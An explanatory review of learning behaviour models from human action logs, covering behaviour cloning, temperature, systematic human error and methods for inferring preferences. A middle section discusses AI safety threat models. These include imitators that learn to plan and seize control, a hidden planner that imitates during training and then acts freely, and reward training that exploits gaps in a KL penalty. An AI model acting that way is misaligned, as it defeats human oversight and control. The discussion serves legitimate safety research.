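# Learning models of user behaviour from logs, and the risk of copying human errors

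## How a behaviour model is learned from recorded actions

A behaviour model is a program that estimates what a person will do next in a given situation. Large amounts of training data already exist, because online shops store their customers' clicks, chess servers store the moves of every game, and chatbot companies store conversations. The program learns only from these records, so it cannot interact with the people in them or try an action to see what happens. Researchers call this offline learning.

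Such models serve as simulated customers in tests of new web pages, practice opponents for chess players, and simulated users for training chatbots. The same technique is also the first stage in building the language models behind those chatbots, so what a program learns from records of human behaviour, including mistakes, matters well beyond shopping and games.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

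A log is a record of what people saw and did, completed before learning starts. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses an Amazon log of 31,865 shopping sessions by 3,526 users who had consented to data collection. Each entry contains the page the user had open, without its scripts and styling, and one of three actions: clicking a page element, typing a query, or ending the session. The log holds 230,965 actions, about seven per session. Only 4,432 sessions ended in a purchase. *SimTrace* (2026) turns the same kind of raw events into shopping actions, such as searching, opening a product page, adding to the cart, removing from it and checking out, and keeps a separate group for actions like "back" that occur on any website.

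Chess logs are tidy. Lichess, a free chess server, records each position a player faced, the move they chose, the time it took and the player's skill rating. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used these games to build Maia, a chess program that predicts human moves.

Most logs omit a lot of information, including the reason for each action. In *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve public datasets of web behaviour and found that none recorded why people acted as they did, and only one contained anything about who they were. The eight datasets from real shoppers lacked the page the shopper had been looking at, and the four that kept the page came from annotators or synthetic interactions. To fill these gaps, Wang and colleagues had volunteers install a browser plugin and shop on Amazon as usual for four weeks. A pop-up, shown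 with a probability of 8%, asked for the reason behind an action. The study collected 28,904 actions and 604 reasons from 51 people.

The people who keep a log also decide what to leave out. For privacy, the plugin skipped the checkout pages, so the dataset counts a click on a button such as "buy now" as a purchase. The team dropped scrolls, which were two thirds of the recorded actions, from the filtered version it used to test models. A model that learns from this version cannot represent a shopper who scrolls past thirty products before clicking on one. A plugin also cannot record what would have happened if the shopper had clicked on something else.

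### Fitting a policy

A policy, written π(a | x), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation x. The demonstrator is the person whose recorded actions the model learns from. Research papers often call this person the "expert", whether or not the person is skilled. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the task. It is about seven for an average session in the Amazon log, and forty for one player in a forty-move game of chess.

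Behaviour cloning means fitting a policy to logged pairs of situation and action by ordinary supervised learning, the technique that also trains programs to label photographs. The situation is the input, and whatever the person did counts as the correct answer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the standard objective, the log loss. Out of all the policies that the model can represent, training looks for the one with the smallest

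total loss = Σ log( 1 / π(a | x) ),

where the sum runs over every step of every session in the log, x is the situation at that step and a is the action the person took. A policy that gave the actual action a probability of 1 adds nothing to the total. At a probability of 0.5 the step adds 0.69, at 0.01 it adds 4.61, and at zero the loss is infinite (with natural logarithms). Making this sum small is the same as making the product of all those probabilities large, so behaviour cloning with the log loss is a case of what statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation: it picks the policy under which the log as a whole was most probable.

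The formula does not account for whether an action was wise. Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator's policy can be any policy, optimal or not. The formula also does not cover what happens after training, when the model's own actions lead to situations that may not resemble those in the log. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and they disagree about how much it makes small errors grow over a long task.

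### A page with three products

Suppose that 100 users open the same page, which shows three products. Sixty click on A, thirty on B and ten on C. The model has to choose three probabilities p, q and r that add up to 1, and its total loss is

60 log(1/p) + 30 log(1/q) + 10 log(1/r).

At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one product to another must leave the loss unchanged, which requires 60/p = 30/q = 10/r. Since the probabilities add up to 1, p = 0.6, q = 0.3 and r = 0.1. The fitted policy therefore gives each product a probability equal to its share of the clicks, which reflects the uncertainty in what users choose. Its loss is 89.8, compared with 109.9 for a model that gives all three products equal probability. A model that gives 0.9 to A and 0.05 to each of the others has a loss of 126.2, because each of the forty users who clicked B or C adds a large penalty.

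The result holds more generally. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with unlimited data, the policy that minimises this loss equals the average of the demonstrators' policies, if each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied any given example. The average does not show how individuals behave. Sixty people who always choose product A, thirty who always choose B and ten who always choose C produce the same expected shares as a hundred people who each choose A with 60% probability, B with 30% and C with 10%.

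A fitted policy gives a probability for each action, and someone still has to decide how to choose actions from those probabilities. One way is to sample, which means drawing an action at random according to the fitted probabilities. A hundred simulated visits then give roughly sixty clicks on A, thirty on B and ten on C. The other way is to take the most probable action every time, which gives a hundred clicks on A. This is better for predicting what the next real visitor will do, since it is right 60% of the time, whereas a sampled guess is right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). It is much worse for describing the whole group of visitors, because it leaves out everyone who wanted B or C. Maia's predictions are the most probable actions.

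Temperature, written τ, is a dial between the two. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the usual formula, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again. For the three products it gives:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.3% | 33.4% | 19.3% |
| 1 (the fitted policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
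| 0.25 | 94.0% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Temperatures below 1 sharpen the policy, so the model picks its most probable action more often than that action appears in the log. Sharpening needs no new data or retraining.

In a task with several steps, sharpening each step separately can give a different result from sharpening the probabilities of complete sessions. If 40% of shoppers begin with a filter and all open the same product, while 60% begin with a search and split evenly among three products, the filter route is the most common complete session, at 40% against 20% for each of the others. Yet a temperature of 0.5 at each step raises the chance of starting with a search from 60% to 69%, because sharpening the first step doesn't depend on how the searchers later divide. Squaring the probabilities of complete sessions and rescaling them gives the filter route 57%.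 Karan and Du prove that the two procedures differ in general. Low-temperature sampling in language models sharpens each step separately.

### Predicting people and doing their task

A behaviour model can be used to simulate people or to act for them. A designer testing a checkout page wants simulated customers who overlook the button that real customers overlook, so leaving out human errors makes the model less accurate. A customer who asks an assistant to shop wants the right item in the cart, so human errors are unwanted. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg express this contrast in chess as two questions, "What move should be played?" and "What move will a human play?"

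Making a model better at a task can make it worse at predicting what people do. Chess programs owe much of their strength to search, which means examining possible continuations before choosing a move. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues point out that developers train web agents to finish a task in the fewest and most direct steps, while real users take less direct routes.

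Even so, the same training serves both purposes, because the log loss is the same whatever the developer plans to do with the model. The data can be the same too. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on a large log of conversations between people and ChatGPT to produce the person's side. Such a model is called a user simulator, and it plays the part of a user to test or train another system. Its turns were less direct and less complete than those of an ordinary chatbot playing a user. On coding and mathematics problems, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 74.6% when the chatbot played the user to 57.4% when the purpose-built simulator did. Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants made worse user simulators.

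Some projects combine the two uses. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants on conversations with simulated users and then tested them with real people. In such projects, the simulator should reproduce human confusion and the assistant should cope with it.

### Random and systematic error

If A is the best buy of the three products, then forty users made a mistake. Some might have misread a price and others slipped with the mouse, spreading their clicks over the other two products. These are random errors, which differ from person to person or from one occasion to the next. If C is the best buy instead, and A drew sixty clicks because it was at the top of the page, the error is systematic. Systematic error, or bias, is a mistake that most demonstrators make in the same direction.

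The log and the fitted policy are identical in both stories, so telling the stories apart requires outside knowledge about the products. The difference matters when someone sharpens the model to do the task, because always taking the top choice picks the best product in the first story and a poor one in the second.

Human chess players make both random errors and shared ones. Weak moves are harder to predict than strong ones, and *Maia-2* (2024), which presents a successor to Maia, attributes this to weak moves being more random, because good moves tend to be obvious while a player can go wrong in many ways. But some errors are common to many players. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compares Maia's choices with those of Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and finds that Maia tends towards captures and checks, as people do. However, Maia showed no sign of the human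 reluctance to move pieces backwards.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg studied shared error by testing whether blunders can be predicted. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and trained one network to predict whether an individual player was about to blunder. It was right 71.7% of the time, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Another network predicted whether more than a tenth of all the players who reached a given position blundered there, and it was right 76.9% of the time. They suggest that the second network was more accurate because grouping many decisions together reduces the noise. The comparison is loose, because positions that many players reach come almost entirely from the beginning or the end of a game. Still, the position on the board helps predict blunders, which it would not do if they were pure accident.

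### Language models and other ways of learning from people

The largest behaviour models are language models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of mostly human text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) states that this is a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, the horizon is the length of the text, and the loss is the same log loss. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* says that when a user prompts GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to act as an agent, the model clones whatever in its training text looks like a demonstration of the task.

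Developers usually continue training a model after pretraining. Outcome training adjusts the model according to how well its actions turn out rather than how closely they match a person's. For a language model, the outcome may be an automatic check on the final answer to a mathematics problem, as Karan and Du describe, and for a chess program it is a win, loss or draw.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals, or "reward", that would explain recorded human behaviour, and developers can then train a new policy to pursue those goals, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the method assumes people choose what gets them the most of what they want, an assumption that behaviour cloning does not make.

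Human-grounded reasoning is AI reasoning that developers derive from human decisions or explanations, or shape to resemble them. For example, Lu and colleagues had a language model write a plausible reason for every action in the Amazon log, giving it recordings of real shoppers thinking aloud as examples. They then trained smaller models to produce a reason before each action. They say these reasons are not meant to reproduce what the shoppers thought.

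Three questions remain in dispute. Does a model trained on a log learn only how often people do things, or also something of the beliefs and aims behind their actions? Do the mistakes in the log cancel out, persist or grow once the model acts on what it has learned? Is a system that learned from human behaviour, or that gives human-style reasons, any easier for people to understand?

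## The case for copying people as they act

Some researchers argue that a program should learn to do what people do, mistakes included. They point out that people can demonstrate skills they cannot describe, and that some products, such as chess tutors, need a model that makes human mistakes. They also argue that a program that imitates people is less dangerous and easier to understand than one that pursues a goal.

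### Skills that people can show but not describe

An experienced pilot can land a plane without being able to state the rule behind each adjustment. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, call such skills tacit and argue that a learning program can reproduce them from a large enough sample of what an expert saw and did. Researchers tested this on balancing a pole and then on flying in a simulator. *Behavioural Cloning*, a project page from the University of New South Wales, recommends the method for complex control tasks that classical control theory cannot handle.

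The main alternative to copying people is to write a reward, a formula that scores behaviour, and have the program search for behaviour that scores well. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, observes that outside simple and well-defined tasks it is already hard to define a reward that produces the behaviour the designer wants. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of researchers who tried to make a simulated humanoid walk and got a bizarre gait that satisfied the reward. Imitation is also more common than it looks. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) points out that image recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, and translation systems copy human translators.

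*OSIL* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety rules. It is hard to write a formula for unsafe driving, but it is often feasible to collect recordings of it, and a program can learn from them what to avoid. The paper warns that the program may not avoid dangers missing from the recordings and may learn the biases of the people who supplied them.

Demonstrations also save money. *JEDI* (2026) describes robots that adapt to a new task from a few demonstrations, without retraining, but notes that they will follow wrong or harmful demonstrations too. This problem is worse for tacit skills, because an expert who cannot explain a skill may also be unable to say which recorded habits contribute to it and which are mistakes.

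### Products that need human mistakes

A chess tutor has to know which bad move will tempt a pupil. A strong chess program can find the best move, but that doesn't show where the pupil will go wrong. Making the program play a random move now and then doesn't help, because pupils make some bad moves more often than others.

Copying people as they act is a stated aim of the Maia chess project. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduce the third version of Maia in *Chessformer*. They list human-like practice games, "capturing natural mistakes" and support for tutoring among its uses, and they also want to model how players change as they improve. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that personal teaching requires a model of the individual pupil, and say they are deliberately learning a flawed human way of judging positions. Their method needs 20 games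 from a player, while an earlier one needed about 5,000. That is roughly 1,000 hours of play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many games.

Psychologists also have a use for models that copy human error. Centaur is a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Binz compares it to "a virtual laboratory" in *AI That Thinks Like Us*, the announcement from their research centre, Helmholtz Munich. The team hopes to use it to analyse classic experiments and to simulate how people with depression or anxiety make decisions, so it has to reproduce people's poor choices as well as their good ones.

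This is the strongest argument for copying errors, but it applies only to models that predict people's behaviour or stand in for people, not to the tutor's own advice.

### Staying close to what people would do

A program that maximises a reward will use any method that raises its score, including ones its designers never considered, whereas an imitator is trained only to match people. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes in an easily understood way. Christiano rejects the idea as seriously flawed, for reasons given below.

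In the post *Just Imitate Humans?*, AI researcher Michael Cohen suggests recording groups of people as they work at a computer, training a model on what they type, and running many fast copies of it. He asks whether enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the narrower claim that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would then accept extinction. A program that took control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an advanced imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's.

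David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a program that imitates people's decisions well has probably learned to plan, because people plan. Perfect planning may be simpler to describe than human planning, with its shortcuts and lapses, so a learning program that is biased towards simple explanations might learn perfect planning instead. Such a planner could conclude that taking control is the surest way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned like that, so the data would count heavily against perfect planning as an explanation. A commenter on Cohen's post was not fully reassured, because a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

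Another worry is that a planner inside the network could imitate people during training in order to act freely afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that, during training, this planner would be useful only for approving the output of the part of the network that predicts what a human would do. A fixed connection could do that equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit this is "not a knockdown argument".

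A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that an imitator wastes effort on people's quirks and biases, while a program trained to maximise reward has to model people only as closely as its goal requires. The commenter concluded that careless developers might build a dangerous program before careful ones had a useful imitator. Cohen replied that an imperfect imitator would mostly get the quirks wrong, which he considered harmless, and that a program trying to take over the world would also have to model any bias that nearly everyone shares.

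### A guarantee for an imitator that can ask for help

These arguments assume accurate imitation, which is hard to ensure in situations that the imitator's data does not cover. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that requests human help when its predictions are uncertain, and proved limits on how much its behaviour can differ from the human's.

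The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies, each a guess at how the human behaves, and a starting weight for each. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights using the actions the human has taken so far. Candidates that gave those actions a high probability gain weight.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more candidates.
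3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives. It takes the action itself with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, θ, it asks the human to choose.

Suppose two candidates remain for the page with three products. One gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The lower probability for each product is 0.6, 0 and 0.1. The imitator therefore picks A 60% of the time and C 10% of the time, and asks the human the remaining 30% of the time. It never picks B without asking, because one candidate gives B a probability of 0.

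If the human's true policy is among the remaining candidates, the imitator's own probability for an action is never higher than the human's. Including the times when it asks, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times the human's, or 1.3 times in this example, so an action the human would never take has probability zero.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If w is the starting weight of the true policy and |A| is the number of possible actions, then over the imitator's whole lifetime

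expected sum of θ³ ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

They also prove that the true policy always stays among the remaining candidates with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the probability of any disaster has an upper bound that shrinks towards zero as the disaster becomes less likely under human control.

The limits are extremely loose. With three possible actions, a w of one in a million and an α of one in a billion, the true policy stays on the list with a probability of at least 99.9%, but the upper limit on the sum of θ³ is about 7 × 10³⁴. The limit on the probability of a disaster then falls below 100% only if the disaster's probability under human control is one in a number more than a hundred billion digits long.

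The imitator did much better in a small simulation, where it chose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency. Each client would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. However, the true policy was among the candidates from the start.

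The proofs depend on that condition, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that it is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. Choosing α well also requires an estimate of w, and they have no general advice on how to get one. The limit on disasters also assumes that the world reacts the same way whether the human or the imitator acts.

The guarantee does not apply to a model trained only on a log, because no human is available to provide guidance. The guarantee also does not rule out common errors. If a human makes a mistake one time in ten, the imitator can do the same without exceeding any of the limits.

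In the comments on Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Christiano questioned how many requests for help the imitator would make. In his example, there are N equally weighted candidates, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one decision, all the bad candidates recommend the same catastrophic action and only the correct one disagrees. At each of the others, a single bad candidate disagrees with all the rest. The imitator can't distinguish these decisions, because each has one candidate against all the others, so it has to ask N times. The correct candidate's weight, w, is 1/N here, so the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a real person might be smaller than 1 in 2 to the power of 100 trillion.

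Cohen agreed with the mathematics but called the situation "pretty preposterous". He thought ordinary data would quickly eliminate most wrong candidates, since at least half would fail to predict even the paragraph he was writing. The remaining wrong candidates would be the treacherous ones, which imitate the human perfectly until a chosen moment. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched a method in which the number of requests depends mainly on the ratio of the treacherous candidates' weight to the correct candidate's weight. Christiano accepted this for humans who behave predictably, but thought the ratio could be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. Cohen expected treacherous candidates to have less weight than the correct one, because they must compute both what the human would do and when to stop imitating them. Both positions are guesses, since neither researcher measured how complicated such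 programs would be.

### When the program cannot do what the person does

Christiano's main objection in *Against mimicry* is that a machine may be unable to match a person. Suppose a person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does, so by many definitions it imitates the person best by knocking them over every time.

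The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, shows why. If the robot takes each action with probability q and the person takes it with probability p, the divergence is the sum of q log(q/p) over all actions. A robot that always fails has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. The person wants the robot to stack slowly and successfully, but any chance of stacking slowly makes the divergence infinite, because the person never stacks slowly and p is zero.

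In a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that a good enough predictor will learn every human ability it is capable of learning. He dismissed the wish for an imitator that simply solves the task as a wish for safe advanced AI in general. His reply does not help the robot, which has already learned everything it can do. The example matters for human error because the person's failures are the part of the record that the robot can copy most easily.

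In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person do the task in a way the machine can imitate. When stacking blocks, for example, the person would move slowly. A second AI system would try to tell the person and the machine apart, and both would try to fool it. This works only if the person and the machine can both do the task in the same way. It also requires new demonstrations, so it cannot be used when the model has only an old log to learn from.

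### Adding a reward to an imitator

When developers train a language model further on a reward, they often penalise its KL divergence from the original model, which was trained to imitate people, hoping to keep it close to human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that this can fail, even though Cohen is one of the strongest defenders of pure imitation.

Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. A reward-trained program that also takes the action 1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator, so it receives no penalty, even though its divergence from the person is infinite. An ideal imitator has to keep some uncertainty of this kind in every unfamiliar situation, and reward training can exploit it.

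Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that after an event unprecedented in the imitator's history, a program can get close to the maximum reward while incurring only a limited penalty. The penalty is smaller when the event and the reward are simpler to describe. More training data helps very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. When the team trained the language model Mixtral in this way, the program exploited the probability that the imitator still assigned to simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. In theory, an imitator that asks for help would avoid the problem, but they had no practical version to test.

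The safety argument is therefore strongest for a pure imitator, especially one that can consult a person. It is much weaker for a model trained first on human behaviour and then on a reward.

### Whether a human-like system is easier to understand

The last argument is that people can inspect a system that follows the steps of human thought. Helmholtz Munich says that psychologists used to have to choose between models that explain behaviour in interpretable terms and models that predict it, and that Centaur does both. Monroe and colleagues hope for chess models that are "both intelligent and intelligible", so that people can learn from and work with them.

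Neither project shows that learning from people makes a model easier to interpret. When Helmholtz Munich announced Centaur in 2025, researchers were still planning to look inside it to see how it reached its decisions. Researchers can trace the chess model's internal calculations to particular squares because its network is designed to handle each square separately. Monroe and colleagues also built this design into Leela, a program that learns from games against itself.

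The readability argument contains two claims that researchers can test separately:

- **The model decides as people do.** Researchers can check whether it makes the same choices and the same mistakes as people, including in new situations, and whether it reaches them by similar steps.
- **Its written reasons are its real reasons.** Researchers can change a stated reason, or the fact it mentions, and see whether the action changes as it should.

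A model could choose as people do but give a plausible explanation that had no effect on its choice. Another model could reason in a way no person would but report that reasoning accurately, which might make it easier to supervise than the first.

The case for learning tacit skills from recordings also makes the second claim harder to support. If experts cannot say how they do something, their explanations may leave out what guides them. A model that learned to explain itself from those experts could give reasons that sound human but leave out the same things.

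## The case for correcting what people did

A program that copies people also copies the mistakes they regret. Some researchers want to correct those mistakes by working out what people wanted and believed, so that the program can serve their aims. Others first train the program to copy people, then adjust it based on the results of its actions.

### When behaviour misreports what people want

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. They eat every bag, so the pantry orders larger bags, then more of them. Its predictions are accurate, but the owner ends up eating more Doritos than they want to.

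This is an inversion problem, because the goal depends on a mental state that the log does not contain and that must be inferred from behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare it to sonar, where a submarine crew needs physics to turn the timing of echoes into distances. A longer log would make predictions of the owner's eating more accurate, but it still wouldn't show which snacks the owner regretted.

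Their main evidence is an audit of Facebook that Mullainathan and others published in 2022. Facebook's Feed ranks posts from a user's friends and learns from what users did with earlier posts. For White users in the United States, Feed ranked posts from Black friends lower, and the reverse was true for Black users. For Hindu users in India, it ranked posts from Muslim friends lower. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much users liked the content. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups of friends about equally.

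Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the bias to quick, automatic choices. People choose friends more deliberately than they scroll, and Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of a recommender system, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The evidence fits their explanation but does not prove it, because people may also hide a bias when a researcher asks about it.

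Experts make automatic errors too. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no diagnostic program that allows for fatigue. Most developers do not collect data on how many hours the radiologist had worked. Baseball umpires are supposed to call strikes within a rectangle, but the zone they actually use is a shorter, wider oval, and a program trained on their calls would learn that oval. Adding more umpires' calls to the log would not help, because umpires share the error.

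Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as reading an article to the end. Where the two differ, clicks are probably a poor guide. A company could also survey a small sample of users and apply the results to similar users. This kind of correction has a precedent in search engines, where people click on the top result partly because it is at the top. Once researchers had measured this effect with eye-tracking, engineers could correct for it. But even slow behaviour contains some bias, and removing it requires a mathematical model of how bias shrinks as people think for longer. Psychologists have built few such models.

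This approach replaces the assumption that the demonstrator was right with the assumption that they would be right after some thought. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede that nobody can measure true preferences. If people's considered answers only reflect what they think they should want, the program will withhold things they enjoy.

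### Inferring preferences and biases together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a small formal technique for solving inversion problems when people give in to temptation or have false beliefs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan later knew of no formal technique that combined the best of psychology and machine learning to solve such problems. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

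Their model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is t days away has its value multiplied by

1 / (1 + kt),

where k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose that k is 1 and the person can have $100 on a certain day or $110 the day after:

| Days until the $100 | Present value of $100 | Present value of $110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | either |
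| 1 | 50.00 | 36.67 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | $100 |

A month ahead, the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Nine days before the first payment, the person values the two sums equally, and after that prefers the smaller one. If each day of delay instead reduced a sum's value by a fixed percentage, the preference would never reverse.

Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee such reversals from people who don't. In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in. She can't simply have wanted a donut, because another branch was closer to where she started. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to the cafe.

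The program works backwards from routes like these:

1. It lists many possible people. Each has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a value of k, some degree of randomness, and either foresight about temptation or none.
2. For each possible person, it calculates the probability of every observed step. A step's probability is proportional to exp(α × its expected value), where a low α means that the person acts almost at random.
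3. It multiplies these probabilities together, and then by the probability it gave that person at the start. The result is the person's weight.
4. It adds up the weights of all the possible people who prefer the cafe, and compares the total with the weight of those who prefer donuts.

In one test, a person chose the donut shop on two trips out of three and took the long route to the cafe on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. A version that did not model temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as random.

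The evidence that this inference is correct is weak. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person making them preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so respondents may have been evenly split. People can also be wrong about what someone else wants, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard of comparison.

The program also finds explanations other than temptation. If a noodle shop near Beth's route is closed, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. In *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine infer another kind of false belief, about how the world responds to a person's actions.

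All of these methods assume that the researcher has listed the right kinds of error. If a person always picks the first restaurant on a list, and the program's model of people doesn't include that habit, the program will treat it as a preference or as randomness. Even a longer list of errors has limits, because a proof discussed below shows that separating people's aims from their errors requires assumptions beyond their observed behaviour.

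### Estimating what a clinician believed

Interpole, a method from Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, estimates what a doctor believed at each visit. It does not require the doctor's beliefs to be accurate or the doctor's decisions to be the best ones. For Alzheimer's disease, a belief consists of three probabilities, one each for normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. After an action a and a test result z, the doctor's belief in each state s′ changes as follows:

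new belief in s′ ∝ O(z | a, s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s,

where the sum runs over the states s the patient may have been in before. T is how likely the doctor thinks the patient is to move from one state to another, and O is how likely the doctor thinks each test result is in each state. Interpole learns both from the log, along with the beliefs at which the doctor tends to order a scan.

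An example with invented numbers shows why the doctor's own view of a test matters. Suppose that healthy patients test negative 90% of the time, and the doctor thinks that sick patients test negative only 30% of the time. Starting from even odds, two negative results make the doctor 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.3²) = 90% sure that the patient is healthy, and the doctor sends the patient home. If sick patients really test negative 60% of the time, the correct figure is 69%. An observer who assumes that the doctor knows the true rate will conclude that the doctor is reckless enough to send patients home when only 69% sure that they are healthy. In fact, the doctor is careful but needs better information about the test.

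Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor with this kind of false belief, who declared patients healthy when about 90% sure. Interpole recovered the 90% threshold, while a method that first estimated the true error rates put it at about 70%. Both methods reproduced the doctor's typical behaviour, so accurate imitation did not guarantee a correct explanation. However, the simulated doctor updated beliefs exactly as Interpole assumes, and real doctors may not.

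The team then applied Interpole to the records of 1,737 patients who visited a clinic every six months. For 6.5% of the patients, the doctor seemed to have ordered a scan too late, because the delayed scan immediately made the doctor almost certain that the patient had deteriorated. Up to 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have changed the doctor's estimated belief much. These figures are better treated as leads for an auditor than as findings of error, because Interpole was poor at predicting which visits included a scan. It scored 0.60 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, and behaviour cloning scored 0.61.

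Hüyük and colleagues also surveyed nine clinicians. All nine preferred a chart of estimated beliefs to a patient's raw history, and seven preferred Interpole's account of the doctors' policy to one based on rewards. The survey shows that clinicians like the format, but not that the doctors in the log held those beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues acknowledge that Interpole does not identify anyone's real intentions.

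Interpole assumes that doctors reason about a short, known list of disease states and that their beliefs drive their decisions. If a doctor postponed a scan because the patient refused it or the scanner was fully booked, Interpole would attribute the delay to a belief the doctor never held.

Three of the same researchers, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), also set out a general framework for such methods in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. They point out that the vast majority of work on imitation and on inferring rewards assumes that the demonstrator is ideal or close to it. Their framework allows for optimistic beliefs, inflexible habits and imperfect knowledge of the world.

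### Motives and goals in everyday logs

The methods so far need a researcher to list the possible states and biases in advance, which is impractical for a record of everything someone does on a computer. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite the inversion problem and give the task to language models instead. One model turns screenshots into short descriptions of what the user did. A second model groups descriptions that seem related or in conflict and proposes a motive for each group. It then repeats the process with the motives from several days.

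Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Statements about their inferred motives averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for statements from an earlier system that mostly reported facts. The motives scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a second study with 12 other people, an assistant used the inferred motives to suggest ways to help with their tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated its suggestions 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for an assistant that knew only the context of the task. Both assistants scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These ratings are encouraging, but people can agree with a statement about their motives because it is vague enough to fit almost anyone.

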